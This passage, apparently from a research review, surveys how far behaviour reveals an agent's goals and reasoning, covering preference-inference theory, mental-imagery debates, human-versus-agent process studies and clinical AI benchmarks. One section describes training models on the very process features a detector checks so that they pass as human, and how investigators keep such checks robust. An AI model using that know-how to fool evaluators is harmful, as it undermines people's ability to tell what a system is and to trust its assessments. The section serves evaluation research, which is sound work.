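Richens and colleagues let the investigators choose the agent's goals, and Bellot and colleagues assume that the observer knows them. A physician's goals are harder to determine. Suppose a physician gives antibiotics to patients with viral infections, which antibiotics don't treat. The physician may want the patients to recover and wrongly believe that the drug will help. Or they may know that it won't work and want to satisfy patients who ask for it. In principle, they might even want the patients to stay ill.

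*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that this problem is completely general. The paper describes a person by a reward function, which measures how much the person values each action in each state, and a *planner*, which turns that reward function into a policy and includes all the person's biases and errors. For any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The person's choices therefore fit every possible goal unless the observer assumes something about the planner.

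Three of the pairs that fit any policy are absurd:

| What the person values | How the person plans |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Takes the observed actions regardless of value |
| Taking exactly the observed actions | Always takes the most valued action |
| Avoiding exactly the observed actions | Always takes the least valued action |

Preferring the simplest explanation does not rule out the three absurd pairs. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a pair, and show that these three are among the simplest that fit, because each needs little more than a description of the policy. They argue, without a full proof, that a sensible account of a person will be longer, because it has to add how strong each bias is and when it applies. Simplicity also does not distinguish a sensible account from its mirror image, in which the person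 wants the opposite of everything and plans as badly as possible.

More data doesn't help, because the observer in the argument already knows what the person would do in every state. An assumption about what counts as roughly rational behaviour does help. People make such assumptions about each other all the time, and Armstrong and Mindermann think this explains why people often agree about what someone wants.

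*Inverse Rational Control* (2018) relies on a strong assumption of this kind, that an animal or person acts rationally on a model of the world that may be wrong. It then infers the model and the rewards together. The method recovered both from simulated agents that searched for food inefficiently, and *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* (2020) reports a similar success for a simulated agent whose states and actions vary continuously. As in Wallace's tests of behaviour bounding, the researchers could check the answer because they had built the agent. The simulated agents were also rational by their own models, which is harder to confirm for a physician. Behaviour bounding does not need to infer the goals, because the expert supplies them as annotations.

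### Goals, settings or nothing

These results are consistent because the observer can vary different things in each. In the medical example, the two causal models imply the same chances of recovery and of good blood pressure after each treatment, and those chances are the transition probabilities that the first theorem recovers. An investigator who applied Richens and colleagues' procedure perfectly would learn all of them and still not know which of the two models the agent had.

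Richens and Everitt proved in 2024 that an agent able to adapt to enough changes in its environment must have learned a causal model of it. Richens and colleagues combine this theorem with their own to compare adapting to new settings with achieving new goals in a familiar one. If two things change in the same step, such as blood pressure and the state of an infection, an agent can achieve every goal without knowing which affects the other. It needs to know once someone else starts to control one of them, so coping with new settings takes strictly more knowledge than achieving new goals in a familiar one. The distinction disappears if the agent can give the blood-pressure drug itself, because the drug's effects are then among the transition probabilities.

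| What the observer can vary | What the choices can reveal | What the observer must assume |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's goals | How likely each action is to lead to each outcome | Competence at goals with many steps |
| The setting | More about cause and effect with each new setting | A known goal, correct predictions in the settings observed and optimal choices |
| Nothing, with a known goal | Sometimes, a decision that the agent won't make after a specified change | The same |
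| Nothing, with an unknown goal | No goal or belief in particular | Any conclusion needs an assumption about how the agent plans |

Armstrong and Mindermann's result doesn't contradict the first theorem, because Richens and colleagues assume that the planner is competent. An agent that pursued the opposite of its instructions would violate that assumption. Once investigators set the goal and know that the agent is good at achieving it, its choices have to reflect how the environment works.

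Investigators can vary an agent's goals and surroundings far more than a physician's. They can give a software agent thousands of strange goals and move it between simulated hospitals. For the physician, they usually have only a set of records from one hospital, where the physician pursued one main goal that nobody wrote down. They could end up with a detailed model of the agent's expectations and only loose limits on the physician's. To make the comparison even, they would have to test both on the same changed cases, such as patients on the second drug, and choose cases where the answer can't already be read from the records.

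## Comparing how people and AI agents carry out the same tasks

An outside observer can record what a person or AI agent chose, how long each answer took, which cases led to mistakes and what the person or agent looked at first. In the 1970s, cognitive scientists disagreed about how much such records reveal about reasoning. Researchers have since collected these records from people and AI agents doing the same tasks.

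### Pictures or descriptions in the head

The dispute was about whether mental images are something like pictures or are abstract descriptions. Someone who imagines the letter R lying on its side and turns it upright might be using a kind of picture, or a description such as an upright stroke with a loop at the top and a leg below it. In 1971, Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler found that the time people need to decide whether two figures are identical or mirror images grows steadily with the angle between them. Many psychologists took this as strong evidence that mental images are like pictures.

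The psychologist John Anderson (1978) argued in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery* that behaviour alone cannot settle how the mind stores information. A theory of how the mind stores a letter, for example, predicts nothing until it is combined with a process that uses what is stored. Two theories can therefore disagree about storage and still predict the same behaviour, if a difference in the process makes up for the difference in storage.

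Anderson's example uses tilted letters. In the picture theory, the mind holds a grid of filled and empty squares. It turns the grid by a small angle at each step until the letter is upright, then compares it with a stored letter. In the description theory, the mind holds a list of strokes and a number for the letter's angle, and changes that number by the same small amount at each step. In both theories, a letter tilted by 120 degrees takes twice as many steps as one tilted by 60, so the two theories predict the same response times. Anderson considers it no more arbitrary to assume that the mind changes a number in small steps than to assume that it turns a picture in small steps.

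Anderson also gives a general recipe. Suppose f translates pictures into descriptions without losing anything that matters, and f⁻¹ translates them back. For any step T in the picture theory, the description theory can use the step

T* = f · T · f⁻¹

If each step of the description theory turns the description into a picture, performs the original step on it and turns the result back into a description, the theory passes through a matching series of states and gives the same answers. To match the response times as well, the three operations together must take exactly as long as the original step. Anderson assumes that they can if the second system works fast enough.

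Anderson concluded that only decisive evidence from the brain could show whether mental images are pictures or descriptions. Experiments are still useful, because a wrong prediction rules out a theory along with all its equivalents.

### What times, errors and instructions can show

Pylyshyn (1979), in *The rate of "mental rotation" of images*, rejected the assumption about timing. Some inputs take longer to translate than others, even when someone is only converting numbers from one number system to another, so speeding up every translation by the same factor would not make the times match. Anderson can therefore no longer guarantee that an equivalent theory with the same timing always exists. Pylyshyn's objection does not affect the example of the tilted letters, because the description theory changes the angle directly and needs no translation. Hayes-Roth (1978), in *Distinguishing theories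 of representation*, also argued that Anderson's theorem does not support the conclusions drawn from it.

Pylyshyn replies more broadly that a theory has to explain many experiments at once. If someone adjusts a process to fit one result, the same process must also explain the next, or the adjustment is ad hoc. Physicists could also fit a single measurement by adjusting mass to compensate for force, but the adjusted values would then fail to fit other measurements.

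The experiments Buller cites measured how long people took to say whether an item was on a short list they had memorised. Each extra item on the list added the same amount of time to a "yes" as to a "no", which suggests that people always search the whole list. If they stopped once they found the item, they would check only about half the list on average before a "yes", so each extra item would add about half as much time to a "yes" as to a "no".

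Pylyshyn used the same approach to test whether people rotate a whole mental picture before comparing it with anything. If they do, a harder comparison should add the same amount of time at every angle. Four people each completed 512 trials in which they judged whether a tilted three-line shape was part of a six-line figure. They seemed to rotate the shape at 121 degrees per second when it formed a natural part of the figure, but at only 54 when it cut across the figure's natural parts. The harder comparison therefore added more time at larger angles, reaching about 0.9 seconds for a quarter turn. Pylyshyn concluded that people rotate and compare figures piece by piece, but did not rule out that the pieces are pictures. The experiment is evidence against one combination of representation and process, and Anderson thought no experiment could show more than that.

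Changing the instructions provides another kind of evidence about why people behave as they do. People who memorise a map and imagine scanning from one place to another take longer when the places are further apart, as if the map in their head had real distances. When Pylyshyn and colleagues instead asked people to imagine a light going off at one place and coming on at another, distance no longer affected the time. The delay seems to come from what people know about scanning a real map, because a delay caused by a fixed property of the mind would not disappear when the instructions changed.

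Each of these inferences needs an assumption that links the record to the reasoning. To count steps from response times, an investigator has to assume that more steps take more time and that each basic operation takes about the same time whatever it works on. In the test with the lights, the investigator has to assume that people did what they were asked. Pylyshyn accepts that such assumptions need independent support, as they do in any science. Buller argues that response times can be evidence for one procedure over another only if each type of mental step corresponds to a type of brain process. If the same step could use quite different brain processes on different occasions, investigators would have no reason to expect it to take the same time.

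An investigator comparing a physician with an AI agent needs assumptions of this kind for both. A language model does roughly the same amount of computation for each word it writes, so its response time may mostly reflect how much it writes. The order of its actions and the pattern of its errors are easier to compare with a person's.

### Thirty short tasks

*Process Matters More Than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines* (Rmus, Hardy and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such patterns can tell people from AI agents. Three of the four authors work for Proof of Human, a company with a stake in the result.

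In one study, 97 people recruited online and three AI models (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5) attempted 30 tasks, mostly from psychology experiments. Each task had at most ten trials and took less than a minute. Each model completed the full set 50 times, for a total of 150 runs. On every trial, the model received a screenshot and returned an action, such as the coordinates of a click, which other software carried out.

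For each task, the researchers recorded a final score and several *process features*, which describe how the player carried it out. In the Iowa Gambling Task, a player draws ten cards from four decks that differ in risk and reward, and one process feature is how often the player switches decks after a loss. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Task, the player must work out whether to match cards by colour, shape or number, and the rule changes without warning. One process feature is how much the player's accuracy drops on the trials where the rule changes.

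People's and agents' scores did not differ significantly on 13 of the 30 tasks. The typical gap on those tasks was only 0.08 standard deviations, so the scores were close. The researchers then trained a classifier for each task to tell people's runs from agents' runs, and tested it on runs it had not seen. The classifier's AUC is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen human run as more human than a randomly chosen agent run.

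| Tasks | AUC from the score alone | AUC from process features |
|---|---|---|
| 13 with matching scores | 0.55 | 0.88 |
| 17 with different scores | 0.80 | 0.87 |

On the tasks with matching scores, a classifier given only the score ranked 55 out of 100 pairs correctly, little better than guessing. With process features, it ranked 88 correctly.

Two of the tasks were CAPTCHAs, the picture puzzles that websites use to keep out automated programs. People and agents selected the right tiles about equally well, but they differed in how much they clicked tiles in sequence and how often they switched between rows and columns. An agent might identify all the right tiles first and then click them in order, while a person might click each one on noticing it. The clicks are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it.

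### Differences that are not in the reasoning

A classifier can also pick up differences that have nothing to do with reasoning. For example, one task measures how precisely the player clicks on targets of various sizes, which requires a person to move a hand but an agent only to report coordinates. The agents also struggled with tasks that had moving images, partly because they saw the screen as still pictures. Rmus and colleagues expect this gap to shrink as models get better at handling video.

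People and agents also received different instructions. In the Information Sampling Task, players turn over tiles to find out which of two rows has higher numbers. People read that they would lose points for each tile they turned over and that they should keep this loss small. The agents' prompt left this out. Unless the screen made the loss clear, an agent that turned over every tile was acting sensibly given the information it had. In a task about choosing between a smaller sum now and a larger one later, people read that there were no right or wrong answers, while agents were asked to reason about the trade-off.

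All 150 agent runs came from three models, and the classifier was trained on other runs of each model. It may have learned patterns specific to those three models instead of patterns that all AI agents share. The models also date from 2025, and newer ones may work differently.

The study tested ordinary online participants on a task that has no experts, drawing ten cards from four decks. Experts might be easier to tell from agents, for example because years of practice let them skip steps that an agent writes out, or harder if both follow the same standard procedure. Comparing groups also doesn't show how much one expert's way of working varies from day to day.

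### Centaur without its instructions

Unlike the three general models, Centaur was built to behave like people. Binz, Akata and colleagues built it from Llama 3.1, a language model with 70 billion parameters, and trained it on millions of human choices (*Centaur*, 2024). Centaur predicted choices better than existing models of human thought in 159 of 160 experiments, according to the abstract of a critique, *Centaur: A model without a theory*.

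Richardson and colleagues report a test of Centaur's use of instructions, which Liu and Ding (2025) ran in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*. As in Pylyshyn's experiment with the lights, Liu and Ding changed what the participant had been told and looked for a change in behaviour. In one condition, they deleted the task instructions but kept the description of what participants did. In another, they deleted both, leaving only the sequence of choices. In a third, they replaced the instructions with misleading ones.

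A person in any of these conditions would lack information that the task requires. Yet Centaur generally predicted the original participants' choices better than the older models did. Past choices alone can help predict the next one, since someone who has pressed the same button nine times out of ten will probably press it again. A system that relied on such patterns could predict people's choices well without working on the problem they were solving.

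However, the test does not show that Centaur ignores instructions, because Liu and Ding used only four tasks and Centaur still predicted best with the original text. An outside commentator quoted in Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* makes both points but thinks the burden of proof has shifted. The article adds that Liu and Ding did not address Centaur's success at predicting choices in scenarios it had not encountered. Centaur's developers do not seem to have published a reply.

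Other critics looked at Centaur's memory and response times. The University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'* reports that Bowers and colleagues found both considerably different from people's. O'Grady (2025) reports that Centaur recalls too many digits and reacts faster than a person could. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) objects that Centaur could probably fit any data with some statistical regularity, even data that did not come from people. If so, its fit to human data is weak evidence of how people think.

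Rmus and colleagues compared Centaur with the general models on process features. Two of the 2026 study's researchers, Rmus and Thomas Griffiths, had also worked on Centaur. Centaur can only read text, so the comparison covers three tasks. For each feature, the researchers calculated a distance by dividing the gap between the model's average and the human average by the standard deviation, which measures how much runs vary. A distance of zero means the averages are the same.

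| Model | Gambling | Card sorting | Information sampling | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centaur | 0.42 | 0.76 | 0.15 | 0.44 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.56 | 1.38 | 1.26 | 1.07 |
| GPT-5 | 1.91 | 1.91 | 0.27 | 1.36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.32 | 0.48 | 1.15 | 1.65 |

Centaur was closest to people on average, but the results varied widely between tasks. Claude was closer to people than Centaur at card sorting and by far the furthest from them at gambling. GPT-5 was close to people at information sampling, even though its prompt left out the penalty for turning over tiles.

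Qwen2.5, a small general model with 1.5 billion parameters, had an average distance of 0.86 from people, which was shorter than that of any of the three much more capable models. A short distance on these features is therefore not a sign of good reasoning.

### Training on the features themselves

If a developer knows which features an investigator will check, they can train an agent to show them. Rmus and colleagues tried this with five models of between 1.5 and 70 billion parameters. They first trained versions that only imitated people's individual choices in a task. They then trained other versions that also received a penalty when their process features differed from the human average:

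penalty = sum over features of w × ((model's value − human average) / human standard deviation)²

The weight w sets how much each feature counts toward the penalty. In an invented example, people switch decks after 60% of losses, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, and the model switches after 90%. The model is 1.5 standard deviations too high, which adds 1.5² = 2.25 to the penalty if the weight is 1. Training reduces the penalty while also teaching the model to predict each choice.

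The researchers trained the models on data from half of the participants and compared the trained models with the other half. They also trained a new classifier to distinguish people from general models without this extra training. They then counted how many of each trained model's runs the classifier labelled as human. The table gives averages over the five models.

| What the researchers checked | Imitation only: distance | Imitation only: passed as human | With penalty: distance | With penalty: passed as human |
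|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features in the penalty | 0.40 | 42% | 0.22 | 66% |
| Other features of the same task | 0.38 | 34% | 0.36 | 39% |
| Features of a different task | 0.62 | 17% | 0.66 | 20% |

The penalty made the models much more human-like on the features it covered, but made little difference on other features of the same task and almost none on a different task. For comparison, Centaur's runs passed as human 44% of the time on the first set of features and 43% on the second. If the training had taught the models to approach problems as people do, the improvement should have carried over to other tasks.

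The largest model trained with the penalty was classified as human in 90.5% of its runs, but its distance from people was 0.40, the largest of the five. The classifier had learned only to distinguish people from general models, so it could presumably miss a model that differed from people in some new way.

This training makes a match without shared reasoning more likely, so the trained features become weaker evidence in the Bayes' rule calculation. Suppose that 90% of people would pass the classifier's check (Rmus and colleagues don't report the actual figure). GPT-5 passed in 7.6% of its runs, so if a run came from either a person or GPT-5, a pass would multiply the odds that it came from a person by 0.90/0.076, or about 12. If the alternative were the largest model trained with the penalty, which passed in 90.5% of its runs, the factor would be 0.90/0.905, or about 1, and a pass would provide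 almost no evidence.

Developers can weaken the evidence this way without meaning to. The models that only imitated people's choices were not trained to match process features, but they still came about as close to people as Centaur did. An agent trained on recordings of a physician at work may likewise pick up the sequence in which that physician orders tests without learning the reasons for it.

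Investigators can protect a check by keeping some features secret or by using tasks the developer hasn't seen. Rmus and colleagues suggest generating new tasks automatically, so that developers can't prepare for a fixed set. An investigator comparing an agent with an expert also has to find features that the expert's recordings don't already show, which is difficult if the agent learned from those recordings.

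### Whether an agent should reason as people do

Many of the ways agents differ from people in these studies are not faults. An agent that has worked out which decks of cards pay best will win more by staying with them after an unlucky card, even though it will seem less human if people tend to switch. Similarly, remembering more digits than a person can is a defect in a model of human memory, but it helps an assistant keep track of a patient's test results.

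Richardson and colleagues argue that AI systems should not have to use the same algorithm as people, a standard they call "neither attainable nor desirable". A language model and a brain are built so differently that they are unlikely to use the same algorithm, and different kinds of intelligence are valuable partly because they solve problems in different ways.

Richardson and colleagues propose comparing seven broad features of how a system works on a problem. These include making attempts and revising them after failure, tolerating uncertainty instead of settling on an answer too soon, and responding to what happens along the way. The features do not depend on a human brain. Richardson and colleagues find the same cycle of trial and revision in honeybee swarms choosing a nest site and in slime moulds, single-celled organisms that build networks between food sources. An agent could therefore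 have these features and still reason very differently from a physician. Even this loose standard can be too strict, since a calculator adds correctly without making or revising attempts.

How much a difference in reasoning matters depends on what the agent is for. Centaur is presented as a model of human cognition, so departures from human thinking count against it, as they do against a simulated pilot in a training exercise. For an agent that only has to choose the right drug, patients' outcomes matter more than whether it reasons like a physician, provided someone can check those outcomes across the kinds of patients it will treat.

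If an agent reasons differently from the physician about patients nobody has checked, the difference alone doesn't show whether the agent will do better or worse. The ward rule was different and worse, but an agent that weighed two hundred test results at once would also be different, and might notice an infection that a physician would miss. To find out, investigators would need to establish which treatment works for patients when the agent and the physician recommend different ones.

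## Clinical AI that reaches the physician's answer

Researchers have compared medical programs with physicians since the 1970s. At first they compared only the final recommendations. Later they also graded the programs' explanations, or changed a detail of the question to see whether the answer changed.

### Prescriptions without names

MYCIN, a rule-based program from Stanford University, advised physicians on antibiotics. The results of an earlier evaluation were hard to interpret because the specialists who judged its advice knew it came from a program and disagreed about the best treatments. In *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979) therefore hid the source of each prescription from the judges.

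The test used ten difficult cases of meningitis, an infection around the brain and spinal cord. A physician who did not know how MYCIN worked chose them from hospital records. MYCIN, five specialists on the Stanford faculty, a research fellow in infectious diseases, a resident (a physician still in training) and a medical student each prescribed a treatment from the same written summary. The researchers added the treatment the patient had actually received. Eight specialists from other institutions, who did not know that one prescriber was a program, then rated each of the ten prescriptions per case as equivalent to their own choice, an acceptable alternative or not acceptable. The table counts the first two ratings as acceptable.

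| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings (out of 80) | Cases acceptable to a majority (out of 10) | Cases with a treatable infection left uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 65% | 7 | 0 |
| Research fellow | 60% | 5 | 1 |
| Treatment actually given | 57.5% | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty specialists (average) | 55.5% | 4.4 | 0.4 |
| Resident | 45% | 3 | 1 |
| Student | 30% | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN had the highest ratings, but it beat the best faculty specialist by only two ratings out of 80, so it is safer to conclude that it prescribed about as well as the specialists.

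MYCIN could also list the likely organisms and justify its advice on request, but the evaluators rated only its prescriptions. If MYCIN and a specialist both prescribed penicillin, the ratings could not show whether both prescriptions were aimed at the same organism.

Different strategies could also earn the same score. MYCIN and the hospital's own physicians both covered every treatable infection. MYCIN was selective, while the physicians prescribed two or three drugs in eight of the ten cases. In six of those eight, one drug or none would have been enough. Someone who prescribes several broad-spectrum drugs can cover the right organism without identifying it.

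Yu and colleagues knew more about MYCIN's reasoning than the ratings could show. One patient had purpura, purple spots on the skin that pointed to meningococcal meningitis. The researchers explain that MYCIN would have treated for that disease even without the spots, because of the patient's age and spinal fluid. An outside investigator could check this by running the case again without the spots. The researchers also knew that MYCIN's rules came from experienced clinicians. That is a reason to expect some shared knowledge, but the test itself provided no evidence of it.

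### Right answers with flawed explanations

In *Hidden flaws behind expert-level accuracy of multimodal GPT-4 vision in medicine*, Jin, Chen and colleagues (2024) examined the explanations as well as the answers of GPT-4V, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 that accepts images. They gave it 207 multiple-choice questions from an image quiz in the *New England Journal of Medicine* and prompted it to describe the image, recall relevant medical knowledge and then reason step by step to an answer.

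GPT-4V answered 81.6% of the questions correctly. Physicians answering questions in their own specialties got 95.2% with reference materials and 77.8% without them, and the lower score was not significantly different from GPT-4V's. The physicians then graded each part of GPT-4V's explanations. They found flaws in about 60 of the 169 explanations behind correct answers (35.5%). Of the 169, 27.2% had flaws in the image description, 12.4% in the step-by-step reasoning and 8.9% in the medical knowledge. In one case, GPT-4V correctly diagnosed malignant syphilis but did not recognise that two skin lesions, shown from different angles, came from the same disease.

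A comparison of answers alone would have missed all 60 flawed explanations. But nobody graded the physicians' explanations, so the study can't show how often physicians also make mistakes on the way to the right answer. The grades are also somewhat uncertain. A second physician graded 34 of the cases, and the two graders agreed only moderately about the image descriptions, with a kappa of 0.47 (0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement).

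GPT-4V correctly answered 36 of the 46 questions (78%) that the physicians missed without reference materials, and the totals imply that it correctly answered 133 of the other 161 (83%). The questions the physicians missed were therefore only slightly harder for GPT-4V than the rest. Two systems with the same knowledge and reasoning should tend to miss the same questions, so this suggests that GPT-4V differs from the physicians in knowledge or reasoning, although two physicians would not miss exactly the same questions either.

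Newer models do much better on questions with images. In *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly answered 96.1% of the image questions on Japan's national medical exam and 97.6% of the others. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Grok-4 also scored above 95% overall, though they did significantly worse on image questions than on the rest. The reviewers examined only the incorrect responses, so the study doesn't show whether correct answers now have flawed explanations less often.

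A model may also answer an image question correctly while making little use of the image. *Diagnostic Accuracy of GPT-4 With Vision in Neuroradiology Board-Style Exam Questions* cites tests by Albaqshi and colleagues in which models scored 62.5% to 76.8% with both image and text, but 21.5% to 63.1% with the image alone. Physicians rely on a patient's history too, so a fair comparison would withhold the text from both the model and the physician.

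### Grading the physicians' reasoning too

In *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024) compared scores for a model's written reasoning with scores for physicians'. They tested o1-preview, an OpenAI model that works through a problem before answering, on 20 cases, each presented in four stages. Two physicians scored the model's 80 write-ups on a ten-point scale for documenting clinical reasoning, and 78 got a perfect score. In an earlier study of the same cases, attending physicians, who have finished their training, got a perfect score on 28 out of 80, and residents on 16.

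The scale measures only written reasoning. An experienced physician may rule out a diagnosis at a glance and not mention it, whereas a language model can easily write at length. The scores show that o1-preview documented its reasoning more completely, but not that it considered more than the physicians did or that its stated reasons produced its diagnosis.

*Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, a critique of the study by allenlimd, makes a related objection to its most widely quoted result. In the version published in *Science* in 2026, the model scored 89% on questions about managing patients, compared with 34% for physicians. One question awards 19 points across 22 possible steps for investigating weight loss and subtracts nothing for unnecessary or wrong ones, so a longer answer can earn more points without better reasoning. In another experiment,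 the graders gave a "helpful" rating to a plan of more than 30 tests, including a bone marrow biopsy, for a patient who turned out to have Crohn's disease, an inflammation of the gut.

*Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation* (2026) compared language models with physicians on acute poisoning cases. DeepSeek's model averaged a near-perfect 4.98 for its lists of alternative diagnoses, but physicians were better at naming the current diagnosis. GPT-5.1 tended to put the correct diagnosis among the alternatives instead of first. This suggests that a grader who checks only whether the right disease appears somewhere would count GPT-5.1 and a physician as equivalent, even when they would start by treating different diseases.

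### Taking away the right answer

Many medical exam questions are public, so a model may have learned which answer goes with which question. Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tried to distinguish this from reasoning by replacing the correct option with "None of the other answers". In their example, the replaced option was "Reassurance". Someone who works out that the patient needs only reassurance should notice that it is missing and choose the new option. A model that looks for a familiar answer is more likely to choose a wrong one.

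The researchers sampled 100 questions from MedQA, a standard benchmark, and used the 68 for which a clinician confirmed that the new option was correct. All six models did worse on the altered versions.

| Model | Original questions | Altered questions |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.6% | 83.8% |
| o3-mini | 95.6% | 79.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 80.9% | 42.6% |

The other three models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, lost between 26 and 37 percentage points.

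Bedi and colleagues argue that a model would do equally well on both versions if it really reasoned through the questions. They did not test this premise on physicians, and there is reason to doubt it. Exam questions often ask for the best next step, which a physician can find by comparing the options. Once the best option is gone, the physician has to decide whether any of the others is good enough, which can be harder.

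The results don't fit pure recall either. A model that had only memorised the answer to each question would have found no match in the altered version, yet DeepSeek-R1 still got 57 of the 68 right.

In *From Small to Large* (2026), removing the answer options from 2,576 medical questions lowered twelve models' accuracy by 31.3 percentage points, although the clinical problems stayed the same. Lucky guesses can explain only part of this drop. With four options, blind guessing adds at most 25 points, and only for a model that would otherwise get every question wrong. The options must also have helped in other ways, perhaps by suggesting a diagnosis or letting a model rule out the alternatives, as they can for physicians.

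Comparing models with physicians on the same unusual questions is therefore more informative than measuring how far the models' scores fall. *Limitations of Large Language Models in Clinical Problem-Solving Arising from Inflexible Reasoning* (2025) presents M-ARC, a set of questions in which a familiar pattern points to the wrong answer. Models including OpenAI's o1 did poorly on it compared with physicians. However, the researchers designed the questions around the models' expected weaknesses, so the result doesn't show how often such cases come up in practice, and a test designed around physicians' weaknesses might favour the models.

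Physicians have weaknesses of this kind. *Artificial intelligence exhibits human-like cognitive errors in medical reasoning* (Petrova, 2025) describes a study in which language models showed cognitive biases, or systematic errors of judgement, in their clinical recommendations. Practising physicians showed the same biases, though often to a lesser degree. If a clinically irrelevant change to a question affects both the agent and the physician, the agent's change of answer is not by itself evidence that they reason differently. Investigators need to compare how much each of them changed, and in which direction.

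### How much one new fact matters

Exam questions usually supply all the facts at once. A *script concordance test* describes a patient and a possible diagnosis, then adds one fact. The test-taker rates how that fact changes the likelihood of the diagnosis, from −2 (much less likely) to +2 (much more likely). *Examining response process validity of script concordance testing*, by Wan, Tor and Hudson, gives the example of a 45-year-old man with sudden chest pain and shortness of breath. The possible diagnosis is a blood clot in the lung, and the new fact is that his right leg is swollen, with dilated veins.

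Experts take the test first, and their answers become the scoring key. The credit for an answer is the number of experts who chose it divided by the number who chose the most popular answer (Fournier, Demeester and Charlin, 2008, *Script Concordance Tests*). Suppose seven of ten experts choose +2 for the swollen leg, two choose +1 and one chooses 0.

| Answer | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
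| Experts who chose it | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| Credit | 0 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.29 | 1 |

The experts themselves would average only 0.77 on this question, so a score of 100% is higher than an ordinary expert would get. *The script concordance test in radiation oncology* (Lambert, Gagnon and colleagues, 2009) reports average scores of 77% for specialists, 71% for residents and 52% for students.

Liam McCoy and colleagues collected 750 of these questions from ten datasets, nine of which were previously unreleased. *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, an early version of their study, compares four models with 1,070 medical students, 193 residents and 300 attending physicians. They later tested ten models and published the results in *NEJM AI* in 2025. According to the PcMED Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?*, OpenAI's o3 scored highest, at 67.8%. GPT-4o scored 63.9%, o1-preview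 58.2%, DeepSeek R1 55.5% and a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro 52.1%. Reasoning models matched or beat students on several of the exams, but did not match senior residents or attending physicians.

In about 30% of the questions, the new fact was irrelevant. The Gateway's *Medical AI lacks clinical reasoning, U of A researcher finds* reports that physicians recognised and ignored these facts, while the models treated them as significant about 90% of the time. An ordinary exam could easily miss this. A language model and a physician can give the same diagnosis while basing it on different facts, just as an AI system and a physician with different causal models can agree on every recorded patient.

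The models also chose the ends of the scale too often, but the scoring may exaggerate how much this matters. *Threats to validity in the use and interpretation of script concordance test scores* (Lineberry, Kreiter and Bordage, 2013) showed that extreme answers earn less credit on average than answers near the middle. In one earlier test, someone who answered 0 to every question would have outscored most of the people who used the scale properly. A model that answers +2 where most experts answer +1 loses credit even though it agrees with them that the diagnosis has become more likely. Investigators could correct for this by scoring only the direction of each answer. The models' errors on irrelevant facts would remain, because the models rated those facts as changing the likelihood of the diagnosis and the experts did not.

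A good score may also be weaker evidence of good reasoning in a model than in a person. Wan and colleagues asked 209 medical students to write down the reasons for their answers. Those reasons agreed with the experts' for 99.6% of the answers that earned full credit. GPT-4V, by contrast, gave flawed explanations for more than a third of its correct answers in the image quiz. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the tasks and the grading differed.

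### Real patients and recent models

The study by Brodeur and colleagues also includes a blinded test much like MYCIN's. OpenAI's o1 and two attending physicians suggested diagnoses for patients from a Boston emergency department, using what the records contained at three points in each patient's care. Two other physicians rated the suggestions. When asked whether a list came from a person or an AI, they answered "can't tell" about 84% of the time. The published version covers 76 patients, and allenlimd gives the share of correct diagnoses at the first and last points:

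| Stage | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Admission to hospital | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

The model's lead was largest when there was least information. By admission, its lead over the first physician was no longer statistically significant.

Researchers at the hospital group Mass General Brigham found in a 2026 study that language models were very good at naming the final diagnosis once the data were complete, but struggled at the start of a case. The best models, GPT-5 and Grok 4, scored 78% on a measure that covers the whole process. This is compatible with the o1 result, because o1 was also less accurate on arrival than at admission. A model can be at its weakest early in a case and still have its largest lead over physicians there, if they find that stage even harder.

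Other recent comparisons favour the models. In *Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), physicians correctly answered 85.6% of 90 questions, while at least half of the models correctly answered 94.4% of them. The difference was not statistically significant, and language models had written the questions. *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* (2026) used primary care cases from Kenya. Clinicians averaged 2.86 for following medical guidelines, while the models' averages ranged from 4.25 to 4.72. The models also scored much higher on logical consistency.

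Models now match or outperform physicians on many written tests of diagnosis. Disagreement between an agent and a physician on such a test is therefore weak evidence that the agent lacks the physician's knowledge, because the physician may have made a mistake.

### When the experts disagree

In one of the meningitis cases, MYCIN and four of the eight evaluators prescribed penicillin alone. The other four evaluators prescribed penicillin with chloramphenicol and rated MYCIN's prescription not acceptable. Since half the evaluators chose the same treatment as MYCIN, these ratings are little evidence that MYCIN reasoned differently from a specialist.

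This kind of disagreement is common on difficult questions. *Comparative Performance of Large Language Models on European Gastroenterology Board-Style Questions* reports agreement of only 43.3% among four gastroenterologists, some still in training.

Investigators learn less from both matches and mismatches when specialists who reason alike often disagree. Suppose two such specialists choose the same treatment in only 60% of difficult cases, and an agent that reasons differently matches a specialist in 40%. By Bayes' rule, a match then multiplies the odds of shared reasoning by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and a mismatch multiplies them by 0.4/0.6, or about 0.67. In the earlier example of a discriminating case, a mismatch multiplied the odds by 0.1.

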